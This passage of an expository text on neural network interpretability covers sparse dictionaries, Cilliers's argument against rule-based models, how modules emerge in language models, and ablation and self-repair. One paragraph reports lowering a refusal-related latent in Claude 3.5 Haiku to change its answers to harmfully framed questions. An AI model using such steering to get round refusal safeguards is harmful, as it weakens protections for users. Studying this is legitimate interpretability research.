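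The penalty on activity can itself distort the features. For example, the word "short" always has the feature "starts with S". An accurate dictionary would activate two latents on this word, for a penalty of 2λ if each has a value of 1. If the direction of the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" part, one latent gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of λ. Researchers found this in the language model Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". When they removed the latent for "short", the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply, while removing any other latent made little difference. Anyone using the S latent to detect words beginning with S would have missed "short", and the reconstruction error would not have revealed the mistake.

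Dictionaries also split single features into several latents. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data made from just two clusters in 100 dimensions, on which a dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower total penalty than the best dictionary with two. A wider dictionary may therefore separate features more finely than the network does. Different random starting points can also produce different latents, although a 2026 study found that the latents that changed between runs had little effect on the model and stayed within much the same subspaces.

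Some features may span more than one direction. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. A dictionary of single directions tends to split a curved feature among many latents, each responding to one section of the curve, so describing any one latent misses the overall shape.

For practical tasks, simpler methods often work better than dictionaries when the concept is already known. On a benchmark for steering a model towards a concept, scored from 0 to 2, dictionaries averaged 0.165. Adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A later study used labelled examples to choose the latents, and dictionaries did considerably better, though still worse than prompting. Their main advantage is that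 they can suggest features nobody thought to look for.

### Cilliers's argument against rules

In his 1998 book *Complexity and Postmodernism*, the South African philosopher Paul Cilliers drew on distributed representation to argue that no set of rules can adequately describe a complex system, and that connectionist models (neural networks) suit such systems better.

Cilliers's 2000 restatement, *Rules and Complex Systems*, begins by distinguishing complicated things from complex ones. A jumbo jet is complicated, but engineers can take it apart and put it back together. A brain, a language or a society is complex because its important properties come from nonlinear interactions and disappear when the parts are separated. Any model simpler than the system leaves something out, and the nonlinearity makes it impossible to predict how much the omission matters.

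On this view, a rule-based model assigns a symbol to each part that seems important, combines the symbols by rules, and needs a central controller to decide which rule applies. A neural network has no such controller, and only patterns of weights, not single weights, carry information. Cilliers compared this with the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that a word gets its meaning from its differences from other words, and with the philosopher Jacques Derrida's revision, in which those relations never become fixed.

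Spurrett's *Complexity and postmodernism* (1999) describes one of Cilliers's examples, a network that Rumelhart and McClelland had trained to produce the past tense of English verbs. It handled many verbs it had not been trained on, yet nothing inside it corresponded to a rule of grammar. The computer scientist John Holland objected that neural networks do follow rules, such as Hebb's. Cilliers replied that Hebb's rule is the same in every network that uses it, whatever the network does, so it doesn't describe what a particular network has learned. That reply seems right, and it applies equally to backpropagation.

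More damagingly, he also admitted that networks in practical use have definite inputs, outputs and limits, and that he saw no reason why people could not reduce them to rules, though this might be tedious. Only large, richly connected networks with feedback could serve as general models of complex systems. A faithful model would have to be as complex as the system itself, so it would not make the system easier to understand.

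### Van der Merwe's objection

Cilliers also held that every model of a complex system depends on a point of view and that none is objectively correct. Van der Merwe (2021), in *On Paul Cilliers’ Approach to Complexity*, argues that this conflicts with Cilliers’ preference for neural networks. If no model is privileged, Cilliers has no grounds for ranking networks above rules. Networks also simplify their subjects, so his objection that rules leave things out applies to networks too.

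Van der Merwe considers three replies Cilliers could make. The first is that networks are best only by the standards of present-day science, but Van der Merwe thinks this would make physics no better than astrology. Cilliers could instead apply networks to systems that are merely hard to analyse and keep his scepticism for truly complex ones. But his own philosophy rejects such sharp boundaries, and his case for networks depends on their resemblance to that philosophy. Finally, he could accept the contradiction, but then he would have no standard for calling any claim better than another.

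The objection works against the claim that networks are the one correct kind of model. But a model can still predict better than its rivals for a given purpose without being final or complete, just as one map can be better than another for walkers. Provisional models are therefore not all equal, and the comparison with astrology goes too far. *Complexity, Post-structuralism, and Consilience* (Van der Merwe, 2026) argues similarly against Cilliers's followers that people can rank partial perspectives and merge them into better ones.

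### Can single directions carry meaning?

Cilliers's claim about meaning is easier to test than his claim about models, because researchers can now look for features inside networks. Byrne, in a review of Cilliers's book, quotes him as rejecting the assumption that "complexity can be reduced to specific features and then represented in a machine". But researchers have found some specific features they can read, and changing these features changes a network's behaviour.

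In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding a harmful intention to the questions reduced its accuracy to 48 per cent, and turning down one latent associated with refusal raised it to 93 per cent. The experimenters did not thoroughly check what else turning down the latent affected.

In another, better-controlled experiment, researchers trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from text in which gender always matched profession, so it could succeed by using gender. A person then read descriptions of the 67 latents that most influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24 to 76 per cent. Switching off 55 latents at random left it at 24 per cent. A fairly short list of features was therefore enough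 to predict and correct an error, although Cilliers thought this sort of description would fail.

He wrongly inferred that a meaning spread over many units cannot be isolated. The 45-degree rotation is a counterexample, because each unit responds to both features, yet turning the axes back gives each feature its own axis. Whether a representation looks distributed can depend on the axes an observer chooses, much as Gershenson and Heylighen found that order depends on the level of description. The network that learned past tenses may likewise have contained readable structure that nobody found by inspecting its weights one at a time.

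Superposition supports Cilliers's position better than his own argument does. When a space has fewer dimensions than features, no choice of axes in that space can give each feature its own, and changing one feature usually disturbs the readouts of others. A direction's meaning also depends on the later weights that read it. Researchers have mostly treated the side effects of steering as accidents of random overlap, and *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that they have made little effort to find patterns in them. If related ideas overlap more than unrelated ones, as chimpanzees and gorillas do in Hinton and colleagues' example, some of the interference is part of what the network has learned, and a dictionary that removed all of it would lose information about how the ideas relate.

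## How do units that start alike come to do different jobs?

Before training, the units in a layer differ only in their random starting weights. They receive the same inputs and apply the same function, and nobody assigns them jobs. Training can enlarge the differences between their weights until a set of units matters much more for one family of tasks than for others. Researchers call such a set a module. Large language models seem to contain modules for grammar and calculation, among other things. But the tasks researchers use to find modules may make the modules look more separate than they are, and there is little direct evidence on how modules form.

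### Why the starting weights must differ

Suppose two hidden units start with identical weights on all their connections. They then have the same activation on every input, backpropagation gives them the same error signal, and their weights change by the same amounts. They stay identical however long training lasts, and a thousand such units would be no more useful than one. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, pointed out that a network whose weights all start equal can never learn a task that requires unequal ones. They proposed starting with small random weights, which developers still do.

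One of their experiments shows how units can then divide the work. A network with four inputs and four hidden units learned to tell whether an odd number of its inputs were on. After 2,825 presentations of each input pattern, the hidden units together counted how many inputs were on. All four were on when every input was off, and one switched off for each input that came on.

Which unit does which job is largely a matter of chance. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a unit's position in the layer doesn't determine its job. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), separate training runs often produce much the same set of features in a layer, and the starting weights determine which unit gets which feature.

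### Two paths with one target

A very small network is enough to show how a slight difference grows. It has one input, fixed at 1, and one output with a target of 1. Two separate paths connect them, each a chain of linear units with D layers of weights. All the weights within a path are equal, with the value a in the first path and b in the second. The paths therefore contribute aᴰ and bᴰ to the output, which leaves an error of

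e = 1 − aᴰ − bᴰ

The loss is ½e². A small change in one weight of the first path reaches the output multiplied by the other D − 1 weights, so the slope of the loss for that weight is −e aᴰ⁻¹. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = e aᴰ⁻¹ and db/dt = e bᴰ⁻¹

The weights in a path all change at the same rate, so they stay equal. If a and b also start equal, they change at the same rate too, so the two paths stay identical and each ends up contributing one half.

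With two layers, the rates are ea and eb. Each weight grows in proportion to its size, so the ratio between them cannot change:

d(a/b)/dt = (b × ea − a × eb) / b² = 0

If a starts at 0.2 and b at 0.1, a is always twice b, so the contributions a² and b² stay in a ratio of 4 to 1. Training stops when the contributions add up to 1, at 0.8 and 0.2.

With three layers, the rates are ea² and eb², so the larger weight grows faster even in proportion to its size. The ratio is no longer constant, but the difference between the reciprocals is:

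d(1/a)/dt = −(1/a²) × ea² = −e

The same calculation gives −e for 1/b, so 1/b − 1/a stays at its starting value, which is 10 − 5 = 5 for the same starting weights. With the end condition a³ + b³ = 1, this gives a ≈ 0.998 and b ≈ 0.167. The stronger path now supplies about 99.5 per cent of the output and the weaker one about 0.5 per cent. A fourth layer would raise the stronger path's share to 99.98 per cent.

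The outcome also depends on how much the starting weights differ. With three layers and starting weights of 0.2 and 0.19, the paths end with about 65 and 35 per cent.

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) analyses this competition in wide linear networks with random starting weights. The paper divides what the network has to learn into independent features, and the paths compete separately for each one. If one path starts ahead on the first feature and the other on the second, each can end up with nearly all of one feature, so the paths specialise even though both learn from the same loss.

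The concentration became stronger with depth, and simulations with nonlinear units showed the same tendency. In infinitely wide layers, the random differences between paths average out, so the paths share every feature equally. At any finite width some difference remains, and training amplifies it. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice compare this with AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network. Its designers split it across separate graphics processors, and the parts learned different kinds of features.

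A temporary handicap can have the same effect as unequal starting weights. In the three-layer example, suppose both weights start at 0.1, but the second path cannot learn until the first has reached 0.2. At that moment the first path supplies less than 1 per cent of the target, yet it eventually supplies 99.5 per cent. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports simulations in which an early handicap to one path let the other learn more of the feature. The effect grew as the paths became deeper, from 2 layers to 13.

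### Larger steps and nonlinear units

The two-path network is highly simplified. Its paths are linear and exchange no signals, and the losing path could have done everything the winning one does. Its training steps are also infinitely small, whereas developers use the largest steps that work.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that large steps can reverse the result. At a learning rate of η, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness of the loss is below 2/η. For a target of 1, a single path of L layers that carries the whole signal has a sharpness of L. If H paths share the signal equally, the sharpness is

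L × H^(2/L − 1)

which is smaller when there are more than two layers. With 20 layers and two paths, it falls from 20 to about 10.7. A learning rate between 0.1 and about 0.19 is therefore too large for the single-path solution but not for equal sharing. In their simulations at such rates, one path first took over almost completely. The weights then began to oscillate, and the oscillations moved part of the signal back to the other path until the sharpness was low enough. This is the same self-adjustment that Cohen and colleagues described at the edge of stability. Kim and Lee saw it in a small nonlinear network as well, but nobody has shown how far it counteracts specialisation in a large one.

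Nonlinear units can specialise without separate paths. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on artificial data from 25 clusters. Each input had 60 values. The first 25 revealed its cluster, and one of the next 25, a different one for each cluster, determined the right answer. A network had to recognise the cluster and then use the value that mattered there, without any explicit indication that the data contained clusters.

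The researchers called a unit specialised if nearly all of its weight was on the two inputs relevant to one cluster. With ordinary units that turn negative sums into zero, 16 per cent of the active units met this test. Of these, 66 per cent also got more than half of their squared activation from their own cluster, whereas a unit that responded equally to all clusters would get 4 per cent from its own. When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, almost no units met the test.

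| Type of unit | Active units | Specialised, as a share of active units | Mostly active on their own cluster, as a share of specialised units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sums become zero | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| Smoothed version of the same function | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| Two sums multiplied, one with negatives cut off | 406 | 44% | 96% |

The design of the unit therefore affects how far specialisation goes. In these networks each unit switches off when its own sum is negative, so inputs reach the relevant units without a separate component to direct them. Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, specialisation lets a network learn from far fewer examples than methods that find one set of important directions for all inputs. However, their clusters were much more clearly separated than the topics in ordinary text.

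### Finding the units that matter for a task

In a language model, researchers cannot read a unit's job from its weights so easily. Attribution patching estimates which units matter for a task by comparing two nearly identical prompts that need different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The score of each unit is

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × slope

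The slope measures how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes with the unit's activation. If a unit's activation is 2 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and its slope is 0.2, its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3. Another unit may react more strongly to the plural, but if later layers don't use its signal for this choice, its slope and score are zero.

Attribution patching gives each unit a score that approximates the effect of replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on another. Making these replacements one by one would require a separate run for each unit, and a large model has millions of units. Attribution patching scores them all using one run on each prompt and one backward pass. But it assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, so researchers usually check the highest-scoring units by ablation.

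### Modules in large language models

The largest study of modules with this method is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). It examined six models from four families, with 24 billion to 123 billion weights each, on 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tasks tested language, such as agreement between subject and verb. Twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The researchers chose these domains because the human brain appears to handle them with different networks.

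For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1 per cent of MLP units with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each list had 2,000 units, two tasks in the same domain would share about 460 units and two in different domains about 120. Two random lists would share about two, so even tasks in different domains share far more of their top-scoring units than expected by chance.

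They then tested whether the key units for one task affected other tasks. While a model worked on a second task, they replaced the activations of the first task's key units with those units' activations on the altered version of the second task's prompt. A model got credit only if it preferred the right answer on both versions of a problem, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

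| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

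Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons, so it heavily influences the average loss of 25.9 points. Giving each domain equal weight would lower the average to about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant.

The results were similar across models. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.70 between models for the overlaps and 0.59 for the effects of ablation. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

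The key units for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, so these modules do not occupy separate regions of a model. Only language also had a substantial share of its key units in the early layers. The modules appear to be small specialised groups among many units that the domains share. When Han and colleagues widened each list from the top 0.1 per cent of units to the top 5 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them.

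The accuracy loss also depends on the ablation method. The main method replaces the units' activations with values from a prompt that has a different answer, which inserts misleading information. In one model, this lowered accuracy within formal reasoning by 32.9 points. Setting the same units to their average activations lowered it by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered it by 6.2. The losses across domains were smaller still, so the modular pattern remained, but most of the 32.9-point loss came from the misleading values. Small losses can also understate a unit's normal role, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for missing ones.

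Using few neurons for each task saves energy in a brain, but a language model's loss does not penalise active units, so its modules need another explanation. Han and colleagues suggest that separate units reduce interference by letting a model learn about one domain without disturbing what it has learned about another. This is plausible, since learning about one ape changed the answers about others in Hinton and colleagues' example. However, Han and colleagues examined only finished models, so they could not test whether interference had caused the units to specialise.

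### Could the tasks have produced the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain often look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. Three of the eight language tasks tested variants of the rule that words like "this" and "these" must agree with a noun. Several arithmetic tasks used the same kind of calculation in digits and in words. If a model has units that help it follow a particular template or give a particular kind of answer, those units would appear on several lists in one domain without doing any reasoning specific to that domain.

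As a control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 small scored 77 per cent on the language tasks but only 3 to 9 per cent on the other three domains. Those scores were below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because the model usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant.

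The control shows that the tasks do not produce the full pattern in every model, but it is much weaker evidence against an effect of the templates. Attribution patching identifies units that distinguish the two versions of a problem, and GPT-2 hardly distinguished them outside language, so the method had little to detect. A model that can solve the problems might still use the same units for different tasks because of the tasks' format.

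Another set of controls tested whether prompts with similar meanings could explain the overlap. Grouping the tasks by their key units recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping them by prompt similarity, as measured by a model that represents whole sentences, scored 0.39, and simpler measures of wording scored lower. After the researchers controlled for sentence similarity, two tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than two in different domains, but only by 0.14 standard deviations. When they controlled for the other measures instead, the difference was 0.38 to 0.47. Similar prompts therefore seem to explain a fair part of the pattern but not all of it.

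Some direct evidence also counts against a pure template effect. Arithmetic and computer code look quite different, yet their key units overlapped substantially more than those of arithmetic and physical reasoning. On balance, the modules are probably real but less distinct than the headline figures suggest. A better test would give the tasks within each domain different templates and use every template in all four domains. Running the analysis on untrained copies of the same models would also help show how much overlap exists before training.

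### The first steps of training

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, made that last comparison in a small model. They trained Pythia-410M, which has about 410 million weights, from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step, using 14 tasks like those of Han and colleagues. They did this twice. Most of their results come from the first 85 steps, though some measurements continue to step 165. For each task they listed the top 1 per cent of units, 983 in all, and measured what share of the units on one list were also on the other. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those from the larger models.

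Part of the pattern was there before training. The two tasks with the highest overlap both tested agreement between a word such as "this" and the noun after it, one with regular nouns and the other with irregular ones. When all the weights were still random, the two tasks shared 15 per cent of their key units, against 1 per cent expected by chance. Li and Li compare this overlap with a baseline of about 4 per cent, which they took from each task's overlap with a third.

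The wording of the tasks may explain much of this. In both tasks, the last word before the answer is a word like "that" or "those", which changes between the two versions of the prompt, so the same random units receive the same change in input. The third task puts an adjective before the noun, so its last word is the same in both versions. Before training, it shared only 3 per cent of its key units with each of the other two. This explanation is incomplete, because inserting a random word before the noun in another experiment did not remove the effect, and Li and Li do not settle on a cause.

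During training, the overlap rose mainly in two jumps. In one run, it grew by about 7 points between steps 18 and 19 and by 15 points between steps 79 and 80, reaching 53 to 61 per cent. In the other run, the jumps came at steps 23 to 25 and 74 to 75. Meanwhile, the members of the shared group kept changing. In the first run, only 165 units belonged to it at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 units entered or left at least three times. A group of units can therefore stay fairly steady in size while most of its members change.

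In this period the model was learning the language tasks but not the social ones, and it made almost no progress on the physical ones. Apart from a brief burst, the physical tasks overlapped about as much with other domains as with one another. This fits the idea that modules form only for tasks a model is learning, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single domain that a small model failed to learn.

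Two runs of one small model establish very little about how modules form in general. The jumps concern one pair of nearly identical grammar tasks, so they show two tasks coming to share units, not four domains separating. The runs differed in numerical precision, and Li and Li could not confirm whether other settings also differed. The learning rate was rising throughout, and they ran no comparison at a constant rate. In one run, the measurements alternated between two procedures from step to step, so the size of a single-step jump may partly reflect the switch. Interference could still cause the much larger changes that came later, so Li and Li go too far in ruling it out as the origin of modules on the grounds that the pattern precedes learning.

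### Routers and experts

Some models have a division of labour built in. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A router computes a score rᵢ for each expert from the token's vector x and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

The k experts with the largest shares process the token, and the layer's output is

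Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x) (summed over the chosen experts)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the shares are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, only the first two experts run. Many models also have shared experts, which process every token.

The experts start out alike except for their random weights, and the competition between them resembles the one between the two paths. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so one with an early advantage can attract more tokens and improve further. To prevent a few experts from taking over, developers add a load-balancing term to the loss:

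n Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With one expert per token, the expression equals 1 when the tokens are spread evenly and n when the router assigns probability 1 to the same expert for every token.

A router is a controller only within its own layer, and it does not determine what the experts compute. It is trained on the same loss as the rest of the network. The load-balancing term is more centralised, because it uses statistics from many tokens to influence how the whole layer divides its work, but it applies only during training.

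Having a router does not guarantee experts that match human subjects. In standard models, experts tend to specialise in types of word, such as prepositions or proper names. One sentence about medicine can then use many experts, and no small set of them is enough for medical questions. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed the training so that experts would group by topic. EMO has 128 experts in each expert layer, one of them shared, and 8 process each token. The method for choosing them has three steps:

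1. Average the router's shares over all the tokens in a document.
2. Keep the d experts with the highest averages as a pool for that document.
3. Let each token choose its experts only from the pool.

The pool size d varies at random between documents so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes. Wang and colleagues also calculated the load-balancing term over many documents, because calculating it over only a few would have pushed each document's tokens towards different experts, against the purpose of the pool.

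The researchers trained EMO and a standard model of the same design on a trillion tokens each. Then, for each subject in a set of exam questions, they removed all but the most relevant experts.

| Share of experts kept | Accuracy lost by EMO | Accuracy lost by the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

EMO's groups of experts corresponded to topics such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and books. With all experts available, it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard model on four of five sets of tests and slightly above it on the fifth, so the new constraint reduced performance slightly overall.

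EMO's developers did not specify the topics or assign experts to them, so the particular grouping organised itself. But they did decide that the tokens of a document should share experts, which moved the specialisation from types of word to topics. This is another case of guided self-organisation. If the pool remains in use at run time, there is somewhat more control than usual, because one decision limits the choices for a whole document. The resulting modules are not fully independent. When Wang and colleagues gave a group of 32 experts extra training and returned it to the full model, the model improved, but it did not perform as well as the 32 experts on their own.

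## What happens when parts of a trained network are removed?

Most language models lose little performance when researchers silence a hundred neurons at random, roughly as expected of a system without a central controller. But in some models, silencing three or four particular neurons ends all coherent output. Both findings come from ablation, the practice of disabling parts of a network to see what changes, and the results are harder to interpret than they look.

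### Graceful degradation

A system degrades gracefully if its performance declines gradually as damage increases. An ant colony that loses a tenth of its foragers still collects food, because the remaining ants follow the same rule as before. A Hopfield network also degrades gracefully. With 100 units and five stored patterns, each unit receives a correct signal of 99 against typical noise of about 20. If 20 units stop sending signals, each remaining unit receives a correct signal of 79 against noise of about 18. The signal is still more than four times the noise, so recall hardly suffers.

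Transformers also mostly tolerate random damage. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, silenced random neurons in the MLPs of three small language models, with 100 trials for each condition. Losing 100 neurons raised perplexity by less than 3 per cent on average. Losing 1,000 raised it from 18 to 21 in one model, from 13 to 25 in the second and from 18 to 113 in the third. In the third model the standard deviation across trials was 191, larger than the average, so a minority of trials probably caused most of the increase. A network can therefore tolerate random damage on average and still depend on a few essential parts.

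### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Early work found that networks were surprisingly robust even to the loss of parts that seemed important. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the layer, which includes any consequences for later layers.

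The total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt whatever depends on the missing layer. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, although the compensation was only partial. Some late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less after the ablation. The model had trained without dropout, a technique that switches units off at random during training, so it had never run with parts missing during training.

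In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair after removing single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They defined it as the drop in the correct logit expected from the head's direct effect, minus the drop that occurred. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, and the model did better without the head.

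Part of the repair came from normalisation, in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall length before calculating the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the divisor falls and the other components' contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head increases the other contributions by 2 per cent. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

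Another part of self-repair came from erasure neurons, which partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons could account for much of the repair on a given token, but they differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

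### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair has one explanation, which generalises the erasure neuron. Some components always push against the main signal. Ablation removes what they were pushing against, so the network loses less than researchers expect, without detecting the damage or switching on a spare part.

To test this, they used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. They gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in whether the last part was true, and asked for a verdict of "true" or "false". In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly supported the right verdict. They then varied the core's signal in steps, on a scale they call the dose. At a dose of +1, the core keeps its normal activation. At 0 it is set halfway between its values for the true and the false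 statement, and at −1 it is set to its value for the opposite statement.

Their law says that the contribution of a later component r to the verdict is

Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

where λ is the dose, ownᵣ is the part that does not depend on the core, and γᵣ is a fixed gain. A component with a negative gain is a counterweight. One with a positive gain passes the core's signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. In a simplified example, the core adds 4λ to the verdict, and one counterweight has an own part of 0.5 and a gain of −2.

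| Dose | Core | Counterweight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | 4 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| +0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −4 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Removing the core's signal takes away 4, but the total falls by only 2 because the counterweight's contribution changes from negative to positive. The counterweight follows the same rule throughout, though a researcher who saw only the first and third rows might conclude that it had switched on to compensate for the loss. One real neuron, in the model Gemma-2-9B, went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the core's signal weakened and then reversed.

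Intermediate doses distinguish a counterweight from a backup, because a counterweight's response should follow a straight line, while a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat until the signal drops below some level and then rise. Of the 81 later directions (single neurons or similar parts of a layer) that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and of these 52 acted as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at +0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9 per cent of each direction's range. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off, so the linear relationship holds only for roughly the range of signals the core normally carries.

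The core consisted of only one or two neurons. Replacing its activation with the value from the opposite statement reduced the models' margin in favour of the right verdict by 53 to 57 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the core's share of the total effect, but the swap reverses the signal instead of just removing it. Swapping every activation in the network would turn a correct verdict into an equally confident wrong one, a reduction of 200 per cent. The core therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the total effect, which is still a large share for so few neurons.

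The evidence for counterweights is good but narrow, since it comes mainly from fairly small models doing one task with a one-word answer. The researchers chose the 81 directions because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere. In an older test case with GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because swapping a signal shortens the residual stream less than deleting it does. The account probably covers much of what earlier researchers called self-repair, but nobody has yet tested it across ordinary text.

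### Three neurons in a large model

Silencing a few neurons can, however, cripple a large language model. Qin and colleagues searched 21 language models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would do this. They added random noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In Qwen2.5-72B, three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion were enough. Perplexity rose from about 10 to 22,400, the model scored zero on seven benchmarks, and its answers to simple questions became strings of symbols.

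The number of neurons that must be removed before a model fails varies widely. Gemma-7B also failed after losing three, and its perplexity rose by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-32B failed after losing 45, and its perplexity rose only from 7 to 101. The share of neurons involved also depends on what counts as a neuron. Qin and colleagues' figures imply about 226 million in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, while *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.2 million in a model of the same size and family.

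Ji and colleagues found the same kind of fragility by searching instead for neurons that stay strongly active on four very different prompts. Silencing 90 of these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced its scores on all four benchmarks to zero, while silencing 90 random neurons lowered them by at most about two percentage points. Qwen3-8B also scored zero without its key neurons, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so a score of zero does not always mean that a model has lost its general language ability.

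Models that process images as well as text can be just as fragile. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made LLaVA-1.5-7B fail by silencing four neurons, two near the start of its language model and two near the end. Making a second model, InstructBLIP, fail required silencing 1,000 to 14,400 neurons, depending on what the images showed. They tested only models with about 7 billion weights and did not establish that these were the smallest sets of neurons that would cause failure.

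### Load-bearing parts or controllers?

Removing the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues identified can disable a whole model, but these neurons are probably not a central controller. They more likely help add and remove very large values in the residual stream. Most are in the last step of an MLP, where it writes to the stream, mainly in the first and last layers, and very large values enter and leave the stream in similar places.

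*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values, known as massive activations. An early MLP adds very large values to a few entries of the residual stream, mainly at the first token of a text. They persist through the middle layers until a late MLP cancels them by adding nearly the same amounts with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the two MLPs are in the second and second-to-last layers. LLaVA's language model is derived from Llama 2, and its four critical neurons are in those same two layers.

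Normalisation makes such values shrink all the other entries in the stream. For example, if a stream has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1, normalisation scales it so that the average squared entry is 1, which reduces the ordinary entries to about 0.06. Without the large entry they would stay at 1, about 16 times as big. The first token's large entries shrink its other entries in the same way, so later layers receive much the same input from it whatever word it is.

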